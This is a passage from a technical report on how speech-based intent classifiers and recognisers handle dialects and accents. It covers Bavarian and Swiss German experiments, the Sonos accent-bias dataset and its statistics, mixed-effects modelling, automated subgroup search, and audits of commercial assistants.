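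Normalisation also narrows the accuracy gap between the eight dialects. Average accuracy ranges from 40.0% (Bern) to 46.4% (Basel) with written input, and from 50.8% (Valais) to 54.1% (Grisons) with Whisper large-v3's transcripts. Bern gains the most, 13.5 points, which suggests that its low score on written input was due more to spelling than to the content of the sentences.

For Swiss German, a recogniser's WER against the Standard German text predicts almost perfectly how well it will work in a cascade. Across the nine recognisers, this WER has a correlation of −0.96 to −0.99 with the cascades' advantage over the text-only systems, depending on the text classifier. When WER is measured against the Swiss German text, the correlation is only −0.65 to −0.73. This is good evidence for using the standard text as the reference when choosing a recogniser for a cascade.

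### Why Bavarian benefits less

Classifying Whisper large-v3 transcripts of spoken Bavarian requests is only 2.6 points more accurate than classifying the written dialect, although the accuracy gap between Standard German and Bavarian is 23 points. The transcripts have a word error rate of 67.1% against the Standard German requests and 68.3% against the Bavarian ones, so they aren't close to either.

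Part of the high WER comes from how the requests were translated. SwissDial's translators worked from the Standard German sentences, so a well-normalised transcript will usually match the original. The Bavarian and German versions of xSID were translated independently from English. If the Bavarian translator chose a different verb from the German translator, that verb will count as an error even when the recogniser converts the Bavarian perfectly into Standard German.

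Results on another set of recordings suggest that Whisper can cope fairly well with dialects from Bavaria. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (Blaschke, Winkler et al., 2025) uses children's bedtime stories from Bavarian radio, read by 19 dialect speakers from all over the state. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 31% against Standard German reference text that stayed close to the dialect wording, compared with 9% on stories in Standard German. Native German speakers rated a sample of the dialect transcripts 3.9 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning.

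The bedtime stories also show which dialect features Whisper normalises. When a dialect word differed from the standard one only in its sounds or endings, Whisper wrote the standard word 75% of the time. When the dialect used a different word altogether, Whisper made an error in 63% of cases. Misplaced word boundaries accounted for 27% of its errors.

The stories differ from the xSID requests in several ways that could make them easier for Whisper to transcribe. The speakers were professionals, and some of them spoke Franconian or Swabian rather than Bavarian. The sentences averaged 12 words, about the same as in SwissDial. In a long sentence, Whisper's language-model component can use the surrounding words to work out an unfamiliar one, but a request like "Zoag alle Wegga" gives it few words to use.

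Whisper may also have been trained on more Swiss German than Bavarian. Its training recordings are not public, but Blaschke and colleagues found no sign of dialect in their description. They add that the models transcribe Bavarian too badly to have been trained on much of it. By the same reasoning, Whisper's good results on Swiss German suggest that its training data may well have included some. Swiss German recordings with Standard German subtitles would be ideal training data for normalisation.

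### Keywords that survive bad transcripts

A poor transcript can still be good enough for intent classification. To find out how often, Blaschke and colleagues had a native German speaker who knows Bavarian check four recognisers' transcripts of 125 xSID requests in each variety. The annotator judged whether each transcript was fluent German, whether it kept the meaning, and whether it contained an obvious keyword for the intent. The keyword had to be spelled correctly and could not be part of another word. The last column gives the text classifiers' average accuracy on the same requests. All figures are percentages.

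| Recogniser and variety | Fluent | Meaning kept | Keyword kept | Intent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, Standard German | 98.4 | 84.0 | 97.6 | 80.3 |
| Whisper large-v3, Bavarian | 29.6 | 20.0 | 56.8 | 59.9 |
| XLS-R 300M, Standard German | 46.4 | 46.4 | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| XLS-R 300M, Bavarian | 2.4 | 3.2 | 28.8 | 45.8 |

Only one in five of Whisper large-v3's Bavarian transcripts kept the meaning of the request, but more than half kept a keyword. The keywords explain how a cascade with a WER above 60% can still identify the intent most of the time. The small share of transcripts that kept the meaning also confirms that independent translations aren't the only cause of the high WER, because the annotator judged meaning rather than comparing words.

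The classifiers don't need a perfect keyword. They correctly classify 45.8% of XLS-R's Bavarian transcripts, although only 28.8% contain a keyword by the annotator's strict definition. They may recognise part of a misspelled word or rely on clues the annotator didn't count. Some of the correct answers will also be due to chance.

On Standard German, almost all of Whisper large-v3's transcripts contain a keyword, but the classifiers still get about 20% of the intents wrong. A better recogniser would fix few of those errors, which probably come from differences between MASSIVE and xSID.

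The low figure for meaning suggests that a cascade might correctly decide that a Bavarian speaker wants a reminder and then set it for the wrong time. The annotator counted the meaning as lost if an important detail, such as a name, was wrong. In one published example, a request to add a reminder for 4 pm today becomes "Stell mal Erinnerung für Heidumphiri Namidogai", which keeps "set" and "reminder" but replaces "today at four in the afternoon" with two invented words. The study didn't measure exact match, which would probably be far below 61% for Bavarian cascades.

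### Would training on transcripts help?

The text classifiers in the cascades were trained on correctly written requests but tested on transcripts full of errors. This may have put the cascades at a disadvantage, which a developer might reduce by training the classifier on transcripts from the same recogniser.

Blaschke and colleagues trained intent classifiers on speech recognisers' transcripts, testing six combinations of recogniser and classifier. On Bavarian, this raised the accuracy of mDeBERTa with Whisper tiny from 30.3% to 39.6%, but lowered that of mBERT with XLS-R from 57.5% to 51.8%. Both classifiers got slightly worse with Whisper large-v3. The training recordings were in Standard German, so the transcripts contained the recognisers' usual mistakes on German but not the ones they make on Bavarian.

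### Does continuous sound explain the advantage?

Blaschke and colleagues suggest that speech-only systems cope better with dialect because their input is continuous sound rather than subword pieces. They didn't test this explanation, but they support it with earlier work in which speech models gave similar-sounding inputs similar internal representations. Most differences between Bavarian and Standard German are differences in sound.

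Among the speech-only systems, Whisper large-v3 does slightly better on Standard German than the average text-only system, yet its gap between Standard German and dialect is less than half as large. Its smaller gap therefore can't be explained by having less accuracy to lose, though that may explain mHuBERT's.

Another possibility is that the speech encoders' pretraining data included dialect. Outsiders can't check Whisper's training recordings, and poor transcription of Bavarian is only indirect evidence that they contain little of it. A model might have been trained on enough Bavarian to recognise common words without learning to transcribe them. In that case, the speech encoders' advantage would come from their training data, and a text encoder trained on a lot of written Bavarian might do just as well.

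Researchers could test the hypothesis with the existing recordings. If similarity of sound helps, the speech-only systems should do best when the dialect keyword sounds like the standard one, as with "koid" and "kalt", and should have no advantage when the dialect uses an unrelated word. Researchers could also change the form of the input. Some newer speech models convert sound into a fixed set of audio units, and some text models read an image of the words instead of subword pieces. If continuous input is the reason for the advantage, these speech models should lose some of it and these text models should gain some.

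### What 412 requests from one speaker can show

The test set is large enough to confirm the main differences but not the small ones. A speech-only accuracy of 72.5% on 412 requests has a standard error of √(0.725 × 0.275/412), or 2.2 points, and a 95% margin of error of 4.3 points. The average accuracy of 61.4% for the Whisper large-v3 cascades has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the errors were independent, the 11-point difference between them would have a margin of about 6.4 points. The real margin is probably smaller, because both designs were tested on the same requests and often misclassify the same ones.

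By the same calculation, the 3-point difference between the best speech-only system and the best cascade could easily be due to chance, as could the 2-point lead of the average speech-only system over the average text-only one. The difference between their dialect gaps, 23.0 and 9.8 points, is too large to be due to chance.

Results also varied between training runs. On Standard German xSID requests, the text encoder XLM-R base had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across its three runs. Whisper medium scored 62.6% on Bavarian as a speech-only classifier, below both Whisper small (69.2%) and Whisper large-v3 (72.5%). This has no obvious explanation, so the study is a poor guide to which size of Whisper to use.

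These margins apply only to further requests from the same woman. Data from one person can't show how much accuracy would vary among Bavarian speakers. An older man from another valley might use broader vowels, speak faster or choose words that she wouldn't. The written results depend on her too, because she chose the spellings, and two translators of Central Bavarian produced scores 13 points apart in Krückl and colleagues' tests. SwissDial has the same weakness, since it has only one speaker per dialect, as *Spaiche* (2023) also notes, but its results are similar for all eight dialects.

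Both datasets consist of read speech. Few people ever read dialect aloud, and someone talking to a device may hesitate, start again or switch to Standard German halfway through. In *TaigiSpeech*, Chang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected more natural requests by describing situations, such as having fallen down the stairs, to 21 older speakers of Taiwanese Hokkien and recording whatever they said. Their dataset has 3,079 recordings for eight intents, but no matching requests in a standard variety. Researchers could use the same method with people who speak both Bavarian and Standard German, but the wording would no longer match exactly between the two.

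### Comparisons in other languages

Bavarian and Swiss German are neighbouring dialect groups that share a standard language, so the results may not carry over to languages such as Arabic. Two earlier studies of other languages also found that speech-only systems outperformed cascades on speech that recognisers transcribe poorly.

*Skit-S2I* (Rajaa, Dalmia and Nethil, 2022) recorded banking requests by 11 speakers of Indian English over the telephone. Two cascades identified 92.3% and 93.3% of the intents, while four speech-only systems identified 94.6% to 95.6%. With 1,400 test recordings, the difference between the best cascade and the best speech-only system is slightly larger than chance would explain. But all 11 speakers appear in both the training and the test data, which may help a system that learns directly from their voices. The systems also trained on Indian English, so the results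 don't show how well a system trained on a standard variety would handle it.

In *SpeechTaxi*, Keller and Glavaš (2024) classified recorded Bible verses in 28 languages into six themes. They scored systems by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights each theme equally. When they trained and tested on the same language, the best cascade scored 59.3 and the best speech-only system 57.0 for languages that Whisper supports. For unsupported languages, the cascade scored 45.6 and the speech-only system 54.0. Bavarian resembles the unsupported languages, since no recogniser in Blaschke and colleagues' study officially supports it.

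The speech-only systems did much worse than the best cascade when the training and test languages differed. After training on French, they scored between 11.0 and 15.3 on other languages, while the best cascade scored 50.7 on supported languages and 25.9 on unsupported ones. Speech-only systems did well in standard-to-dialect transfer, even though it also involves training on one variety and testing on another. A likely reason is that most Bavarian words sound something like their Standard German equivalents, whereas French words sound nothing like those of Tamil or Yoruba. This fits the idea that speech encoders transfer better between varieties that sound alike, though the two studies also differ in their models and tasks.

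Blaschke and colleagues left out systems built on large language models because they couldn't have ensured that the text and speech versions were trained on the same labelled examples. The evidence on such systems is mixed. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) finds that some language models that accept speech work internally much like a recogniser followed by a text model, so they might not share the advantage of speech-only systems. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), however, accented speech lowered task completion by an average of 10 points for cascaded voice agents but caused no significant loss of accuracy for agents that process speech directly.

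Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, found the opposite of the Bavarian result. They had four language models translate sentences in 20 Japanese dialects into English, from text and from speech, and divided each model's score on dialect by its score on standard Japanese. This ratio was lower for speech than for text in seven of eight BLEU comparisons. For Llama, on one of the two sets of sentences, it was 0.84 for text and 0.70 for speech.

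Part of that difference may come from the recordings, because the standard Japanese was synthetic and the dialect was spoken by real people. The tasks also differ, since every dialect word the model misunderstands makes a translation worse, while the model needs to recognise only one word to label a request about alarms correctly.

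## Separating dialect from age, gender and individual voices

One woman recorded both the Standard German and the Bavarian requests in xSID-audio, so differences between speakers can't explain the gap between them. Most tests of regional speech can't use a single speaker, because few people have, for example, both a Texas and a New York accent. These tests compare different people, who may also differ in age, gender or microphone.

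A confounder is a factor that affects accuracy and is more common in one group than in the other. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, simulated two groups of 5,000 recordings with the same underlying error rate. They then added a factor that raised errors by about 11% to 90% of the recordings in one group and 10% in the other. A plain comparison of error rates showed a significant difference between the groups in 83% of 1,000 runs. Adjusting for the factor reduced this to 5%, the rate expected by chance.

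Something as ordinary as loudness can confound comparisons between dialects. In *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (2026), the statistical model that best predicted errors used loudness and the speaker's gender, but not the speaker's country. Captions were significantly better for speakers from Puerto Rico and Peru than for speakers from Mexico, and no other country differed significantly from Mexico.

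### The Sonos recordings

The largest study of regional accents in voice commands comes from the loudspeaker maker Sonos. *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset* (Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues, 2024) describes 170,413 music requests by 1,038 people living in the United States. Six of the eight accent groups are native speakers of American English from different regions. The other two are native speakers of Asian languages from South or East Asia and native speakers of Spanish from Latin America. The speakers also gave their age and gender, and 98 of them, about half African American and half white, gave their ethnicity.

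The dataset labels speakers by "dialectal region", but all of them read prompts aloud, so the groups differ only in accent, as in ITALIC. For example, many Southerners pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike.

The requests cover 32 intents. One, PlayMusic, requires the system to recognise names such as "Abbey Road". The other 31 are mostly short commands like "fast forward a little".

Sekkat and colleagues tested a cascaded system in which wav2vec 2.0, a speech encoder from Meta, transcribed each request and a BERT classifier extracted the intent and details from the transcript. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on 30 hours of recordings from 192 of the speakers, then tested the system on 94,504 recordings from 572 others. By exact match, the system was correct on 89% of the requests, including 99% of the short commands but only 76% of the requests to play music.

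These are the results by region. The accuracies follow from the regression output that Sekkat and colleagues published with their code.

| Group | Test speakers | Recordings | Odds ratio against the Asian group | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inland North | 73 | 12,435 | 3.52 | 92.2 |
| Mid-Atlantic | 111 | 18,550 | 3.12 | 91.3 |
| Western | 87 | 13,849 | 3.02 | 91.1 |
| Southern | 97 | 15,546 | 3.00 | 91.0 |
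| Midland | 73 | 12,554 | 2.95 | 90.9 |
| New England | 43 | 6,934 | 2.89 | 90.7 |
| Latin American | 56 | 9,408 | 1.15 | 79.5 |
| Asian | 32 | 5,228 | 1 | 77.1 |

### From odds ratios to percentages

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. If a system classifies 80% of requests correctly, the odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's.

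Sekkat and colleagues estimated the odds ratios with logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds from a speaker's characteristics. For region alone, the equation is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β(region)

where *p* is the probability that the system understands a request, β₀ describes a reference group and β(region) is the difference between a region and that group. The logarithm is useful because it can take any value. If the equation added effects directly to *p*, it could predict an accuracy above 100%.

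The Asian group is the reference group, and its β₀ of 1.214 gives odds of *e*^1.214, or 3.37 to 1. The coefficient for Southern speakers is 1.0995, so their odds ratio is *e*^1.0995, or 3.00, and their odds are 3.37 × 3.00, or 10.1 to 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives 91.0% for Southern speakers (10.1/11.1) and 77.1% for the Asian group (3.37/4.37).

The system understands 91 in 100 requests from Southern speakers and 77 in 100 from the Asian group, which makes the odds of success three times as high for Southern speakers. Sekkat and colleagues describe requests from the American regions as having "around 3 times more chance" of success, which is easy to misread as three times the success rate.

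In the table, the six native groups average 91.2% and the two non-native groups 78.7%, a difference of more than 12 points. The best and worst native regions are only about 1.5 points apart. The study is good evidence that this system serves non-native speakers worse, but it provides much less evidence about regional accents of American English.

Part of the 12 points may come from how Sekkat and colleagues chose the final version of the recogniser. They kept the version that did best on a development set of 38 speakers, none of them non-native. The Asian group also mixes very different accents, and Sekkat and colleagues write that they should probably have separated Indian English from the rest.

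### Why the gender difference disappears

On its own, gender seems to matter slightly. Accuracy is 89.6% for men and 89.1% for women, which gives men 1.05 times the odds of being classified correctly. The p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if none exists, is 0.017, below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

When Sekkat and colleagues add region to their statistical model, the p-value for gender rises to 0.8, because the two non-native groups supply a larger share of the women's recordings (16.8%) than of the men's (13.6%). Given the 12.6-point gap between native and non-native speakers, this imbalance alone would put women about 0.4 points behind men, most of the observed half-point gap.

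To decide whether an extra variable improves the predictions, Sekkat and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio test. A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the successes and failures that actually occurred. Adding a variable can never lower the best achievable likelihood, so the question is whether the increase is larger than an irrelevant variable would produce. The test statistic is twice the increase in the logarithm of the likelihood:

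*T* = 2 × (log-likelihood with the variable − log-likelihood without it)

With gender alone, the log-likelihood is −32,198. Adding region raises it to −31,324, so *T* is 1,748. Region adds seven coefficients, one for each group except the reference. If these were irrelevant, *T* would exceed 14.07 only 5% of the time, so region clearly improves the fit. Adding gender to a model that already has region gives a *T* of 0.05, far below the one-coefficient threshold of 3.84, so gender contributes practically nothing.

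Age is harder to separate from region. Speakers over 54 have 1.70 times the odds of success of those aged 17 to 28, and children aged 9 to 16 have 0.85 times the odds of that same group. People over 54 supply 15% of the Mid-Atlantic recordings but only 2% of the Asian ones, so the difference between these two groups partly reflects age. Adjusting for age lowers the Mid-Atlantic odds ratio from 3.12 to 2.91.

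Sekkat and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their appendix that age doesn't confound region. They count a variable as a confounder only if adding it changes which results are significant, and region stays significant when age is added. That is a weak criterion for a dataset this large, because an effect could lose most of its size and still be significant. The change in region's odds ratio is a better guide, and it is modest.

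The equation also treats the effect of age as the same in every group, but the system is more accurate for younger speakers than older ones in the two non-native groups and less accurate for them in the native groups. A regression can include a separate age effect for each group if there is enough data to estimate it. Only 6% of the Asian group's recordings come from people over 41, probably about two speakers.

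### White and African American speakers

White speakers have 1.59 times the odds of African American speakers of being classified correctly. The accuracy gap this implies depends on the baseline. If accuracy for African American speakers were 50%, it would be 61% for white speakers, but if it were 97%, it would be 98% for white speakers. The reported p-value of 0.000055 is consistent with accuracies of around 97% and 98%, because with more than 7,000 recordings per group, the same odds ratio at a lower accuracy would have produced a far smaller p-value. The gap is therefore probably about one percentage point, although the classifier would still fail about one and a half times as often for African American speakers.

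Ethnicity is only a rough stand-in for dialect. Not every African American speaks African American English, and those who do were reading standard sentences. The two groups also differ in age. People over 54 made 31% of the white speakers' recordings but only 12% of the African American speakers', though adding age to the model didn't improve it significantly.

Other studies have found larger differences in the same direction. Liu and colleagues cite one in which five speech recognisers had an average WER of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), every recogniser was less accurate for Black native speakers of English than for any other group, even when the comparison was limited to native speakers.

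### Differences among the native regions

The appendix to the Sonos study contains one significant difference between native regions. Among the 98 speakers with an ethnicity label, Mid-Atlantic speakers have 0.6 times the odds of Inland North speakers. In the full test set, the odds ratio is 0.89, and the Mid-Atlantic group has the second-best score of the six groups.

A stable effect of accent should not vary this much. The smaller comparison has only about 30 Mid-Atlantic and 20 Inland North speakers, so a few who are hard to understand could have caused its result. Ethnicity might also contribute, since 42% of the African American recordings are from the Mid-Atlantic, compared with 15% of the white ones. Sekkat and colleagues report that including ethnicity doesn't change their conclusion about region, but by their definition this means only that the same results remain significant.

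The prompts could also produce small regional differences. The system does 23 points worse on PlayMusic than on the other requests, so a region where PlayMusic's share of the prompts was 7 percentage points higher would score 1.6 points lower. That equals the whole spread among the native regions. Sekkat and colleagues assume that every speaker's prompts are equally hard, but anyone with the dataset could test whether this matters by adding the type of request to the regression.

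### 5,228 recordings but only 32 voices

The regression treats the 94,504 recordings as independent, as if each came from a different person, but the 32 Asian test speakers supply 5,228 recordings, an average of 163 each. If one of them speaks slowly, hesitates or has a lisp, many of that person's requests may fail for the same reason. Sekkat and colleagues found several people for whom the system performed much worse than for others in the same group.

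The effective sample size is the number of independent recordings that would give the same precision. For *n* recordings, with *m* from each speaker, it is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the within-speaker correlation. It is 0 if a failure makes another failure by the same person no more likely, and 1 if all of a person's requests succeed or all fail. Sekkat and colleagues don't report it. Suppose that it is 0.05, which would mean that the accuracy of individual Asian speakers typically differs from the group's average by about 9 points. The divisor is then 1 + 162.4 × 0.05, or 9.1, and the 5,228 recordings are worth about 573 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01 they would be worth about 1,990, and with 0.10 only about 300.

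Since the margin of error depends on the square root of the sample size, it triples when ρ is 0.05. The effect on three of the comparisons is as follows, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% margin if recordings are independent | 95% margin if ρ is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern and Asian | 13.9 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Latin American and Asian | 2.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Inland North and New England | about 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

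The large gap between native and non-native speakers remains clearly significant even if the recordings are not independent, which is the more realistic assumption. The other two differences seem significant if the recordings are independent, but could otherwise be due to chance. Correcting for this dependence would also make the difference between white and African American speakers statistically insignificant.

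Another result in the appendix supports this. Sekkat and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, which compares the averages of several groups, and found significant differences for age and region but not for gender or ethnicity. For age, the p-value is about 10⁻¹⁵, compared with about 10⁻⁸⁰ for a test on individual recordings. This large difference suggests that the analysis used one average per speaker, which avoids counting the same voice many times.

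Sekkat and colleagues acknowledge that they could have modelled differences between speakers, but argue that this would complicate the method "without bringing massive improvements". They say they wanted a simple procedure with easily interpreted results. Their argument holds for their main finding. But a developer checking whether an assistant works as well in New England as in the Midland is looking for differences of a point or two, and at that scale their method will often show a gap where none exists.

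### Giving each speaker an effect

The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which gives every speaker a separate adjustment. For exact match, the equation becomes

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β(region) + *r*(speaker)

The adjustment *r* is positive for speakers whose requests the system classifies unusually well and negative for those whose requests it classifies badly. The model assumes that these adjustments follow a bell curve centered on zero, and the curve's width is estimated from the data. If individuals vary a lot, it takes data from many speakers to attribute a difference to their region. The same equation can include age, gender and type of request.

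Liu and colleagues use a version of the mixed-effects model for word errors. In one simulation, they gave two groups the same true error rate and 5,000 recordings each, but let error rates vary between speakers. With 100 speakers and the larger of two levels of variation, the ordinary method wrongly reported a significant difference 42.6% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the mixed-effects model. With 500 speakers and the same number of recordings, the ordinary method's rate fell to 14.9%.

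Liu and colleagues also compared men and women reading English audiobooks. Under the ordinary method, men's word error rate was significantly lower on one test set of 40 speakers, at 0.86 times women's, and significantly higher on another of 33 speakers, at 1.34 times women's. Neither difference was significant when they included speaker effects. When they also included a numerical representation of each sentence's content, the ratio on the first set moved from 0.88 to 1.01, so that difference apparently came from what the men and women had read.

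A dialect test could separate the effects of wording and pronunciation by controlling for wording. If people choose their own words and a gap between dialects remains after this control, pronunciation is the likely cause.

Averaging each speaker's results before comparing groups is simpler and often good enough. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) does this with the Sonos recordings and two recognisers that transcribe speech sounds instead of words. It reports a modest but significant age effect for speakers aged 42 to 54.

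Researchers can also study a dialect feature within each person's speech. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) compares full and reduced pronunciations, such as "cold" with and without its final "d". Its statistical model gives each speaker a separate baseline and lets the effect of reduction vary from person to person. Reduced pronunciations still led to significantly more errors, while gender made no significant difference. Because the same people produce both forms, a generally unclear voice can't explain the result.

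None of these models can make up for missing speakers. The Sonos study has 80 combinations of region, age and gender, so its 572 test speakers average about seven per combination. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* also had too few people to draw conclusions about many first languages when it accounted for every demographic variable at once. It therefore dropped gender, age and socio-economic background, which had shown no significant effect. This leaves more data for each comparison, but it is risky in a small sample, where a real effect can easily fail to reach significance.

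### Searching for weak groups automatically

In all these studies, researchers decided beforehand which groups to compare. DivExplorer, a program by Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, instead searches through combinations of characteristics for groups with high subgroup divergence. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Subgroup Performance In End-to-End Speech Models*, first applied it to spoken commands, and a later paper by Koudounas and colleagues extended the work to more datasets. The procedure has five steps:

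1. The researchers label each recording with whatever they know about it, such as the speaker's gender, the intent, the number of words and the speaking rate.
2. They divide numerical values into three ranges, so that speaking rate becomes low, medium or high.
3. The program forms every combination of labels that covers at least 3% of the recordings. It can skip most combinations, because adding a condition never makes a group larger. If "women with a high speaking rate" is already too small, so is every narrower group within it.
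4. For each remaining group, it calculates the subgroup divergence and divides it by its standard error. Koudounas and colleagues treat a result above 2 as significant.
5. It ranks the groups and calculates how much each label contributes to a group's divergence.

The last step uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a team's result among its members. In an invented example, accuracy is 6 points below average for fast speech, 2 points below for men and 12 points below for men speaking fast. If we add fast speech first, it accounts for 6 points and being male for the other 6. If we add being male first, it accounts for 2 points and fast speech for 10. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 8 points for fast speech and 4 for being male.

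On Fluent Speech Commands, a dataset of English home commands collected by Lugosch and colleagues, the program examined 47,736 groups in just over a second. The model was a speech-only system based on wav2vec 2.0, with an overall accuracy of 91.7%. The group with the lowest accuracy was men aged 22 to 40 who spoke fast, had long silences in their recordings, and gave commands that named no room. Accuracy for them was 60.5%, 31.2 points below the overall figure. For women with otherwise identical labels, it was 0.65 points below. Across all groups, short recordings, few words and fast speech tended to lower accuracy.

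On SLURP, the group with the lowest accuracy was defined by a single label, "quirky", and included no speaker characteristics in its definition. Accuracy on these requests was 67.4%, 19.5 points below the average of 86.9%.

The worst group also depends on the model. With HuBERT, a different speech encoder, overall accuracy on Fluent Speech Commands was 98.4%, and the largest negative divergence shrank to 9.1 points. So developers have to search for the worst group again after replacing a model.

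The finding about fast-speaking men is weaker than its score of 7.05 suggests, because it rests on only a few speakers. More than 2,000 of the 47,736 groups could pass the threshold by chance. This group's score is too high for that explanation, but the calculation treats recordings as independent, as in the Sonos study. The group's roughly 120 recordings must all come from a few men, since the whole test set has only ten speakers. SLURP's test set has 142 speakers, and a difficult type of request is less likely to depend on one person's voice.

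### What the search misses without dialect labels

The program can only combine labels that the dataset includes. Koudounas and colleagues had speakers' gender, age and country in Fluent Speech Commands, and their gender and country in SLURP. Neither dataset records regional dialect. In their earlier paper, they also left out first language and fluency, because these were the same for every speaker in the Fluent Speech Commands test set.

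The search can then miss a dialect gap entirely if dialect speakers are spread evenly across ages, genders, speaking rates and intents, because they lower every group's accuracy equally.

If dialects are spread unevenly across another trait, such as speaking speed, a dialect gap may look like an effect of that trait. For example, if an assistant handles a dialect poorly and its speakers talk faster than average, they would lower the score for fast speech, and a developer might conclude that speed is the problem. Improving recognition of fast speech would then do little for these speakers.

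Grouping people by the sound of their voices requires no labels. Koudounas and colleagues mention earlier work that did this and found groups whose speech was poorly recognized, but they note that it is hard to tell what the members of such a group have in common. To find out, a tester could listen to a sample from each group or ask its members where they grew up.

The Sonos recordings have region labels, so DivExplorer could search them for combinations of region, age and type of request. However, a search limited to groups with at least 3% of the test recordings would skip Asian children, who supply about 1,200, or 1.3%.

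## Testing the assistants people use

Most of the experiments so far used systems that researchers had built themselves. A commercial assistant may have a smaller dialect gap, because its recogniser may have been trained on millions of real requests, some in dialect. But the gap may also be larger, because the assistant has to pick up voices from across a noisy kitchen.

No one appears to have published intent accuracy by dialect for an assistant on sale in late 2026. Abboud and Oz's figures for Alexa come closest, but they combine intents with details and rely on a program's estimate of which requests were in dialect. The other evidence is indirect, from tests of speech recognisers, question answering and voice agents.

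### What outsiders and companies can see

An outside tester can play recordings to a smart speaker or ask people to talk to it. Recordings give every device the same request, and the tester can play them again after each software update. Testing with people takes more time, but it shows what happens after a failure. Most dialect speakers in Liang and Wassink's survey repeat themselves, so the tester should count attempts as well as eventual successes.

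The tester judges success by the result, such as whether the right lamp comes on. If the lamp stays off, the cause could be the recogniser, the classifier or the lamp itself. Alexa users can narrow this down a little by playing back their recorded requests in a privacy dashboard (Amazon, 2026).

*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) recommends that an audit include ordinary service requests. Even a small pilot should report the number of speakers and recordings, the devices used and the recording conditions.

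The company can see far more because it has the requests of all its users, including those they correct seconds later or abandon halfway. It could check, for example, whether people in Munich repeat themselves more often than people in Hanover, but its logs don't normally record who speaks dialect.

### How Amazon looked for badly served users

Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, tried two ways around this problem with anonymised American requests to Amazon's assistant.

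One team matched devices to ZIP codes and used census data to find ZIP codes where one demographic category made up at least 75% of the population. For each category, they looked at the recogniser's confidence, which is its own estimate of how likely its transcripts are to be correct. This requires no human transcripts, so they could apply it to millions of hours of speech. They chose the category with the largest confidence gap but don't name that category. It covered 431 of 41,696 ZIP codes and 0.8% of the population. On a smaller set of transcribed requests, the word error rate in those ZIP codes was 41.7% higher than in all others.

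The other method grouped people by voice. A program turned the sound of each speaker's wake word, the word that activates the device, into a list of numbers describing the voice. It then sorted the speakers into 50 clusters of similar voices. The lowest-confidence tenth of the clusters contained 10% of the population, and their WER was 65% higher than everyone else's.

Dheram and colleagues conclude that grouping speakers by voice is better at finding disparities. They did find a larger group with a larger gap this way, but they had selected the clusters for low confidence, so a large gap was to be expected. They also hadn't analysed who was in the clusters, which could consist of dialect speakers, but also of children or people with poor microphones.

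The geographic figure is easier to interpret but probably understates the gap for the people affected. When the team gathered extra training recordings from the worst-served ZIP codes, a program that classified recordings by sound assigned only 40% of them to the badly served group. If the speakers in that 40% accounted for the whole gap, their word error rate (WER) would be about twice that of other users.

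These gaps are all relative, and Amazon didn't publish the underlying error rates, so their size in percentage points is unknown. The mix of intents was similar in both sets of ZIP codes, so different requests don't explain the gap. The study doesn't report how often the assistant identified the intent correctly.

Human transcribers also found requests from the worst-served ZIP codes harder to understand. Three people transcribed each request independently, and all three agreed on 40.5% of requests from those ZIP codes, compared with 51.0% elsewhere. Some of the recogniser's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the reference transcripts.

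### Audits of commercial recognisers

Outside researchers have mostly tested the speech recognisers that companies sell to developers, because anyone with an account can send recordings to these services. The companies' own assistants may use different recognisers.

In the best-known audit, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five recognisers on interviews and found that the average WER was almost twice as high for Black speakers as for white ones. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* that the interviews came from two separate collections, one of African American speech and one from California. Differences in recording conditions may have contributed to the gap. Lin and colleagues cite a 2017 audit by Tatman as evidence of higher error rates for regional dialects.

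Veliche and colleagues at Meta built the Fair-Speech dataset, which is closer to how people use an assistant. They paid 593 people in the United States to record about 26,500 voice commands. The speakers answered prompts, such as how they would search for a song, instead of reading from a script.

OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 had a word error rate (WER) of 9.5% for Black speakers and 4.0% for white speakers. A Meta recogniser trained on more than two million hours of social media videos had rates of 4.9% and 4.0%. The Meta recogniser's gap was wider when Veliche and colleagues gave each speaker a separate adjustment, using the method of Liu and colleagues. White speakers' error rate was then 0.51 times that of Black speakers, compared with 0.82 times in the simple averages. A few white speakers with very high error rates may have raised their group's average.

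Gender may explain part of this gap. Men had a higher WER than women with every recogniser, and they supplied far more of the Black speakers' recordings than women did. The published comparisons each cover only one characteristic, so they don't separate the effect of gender from that of race.

Fair-Speech can't show a regional dialect gap either. The three groups in the paper's "geographic variation" category are income brackets. The dataset sorts commands into seven broad areas, such as music and calling, and provides transcripts but no intent labels.

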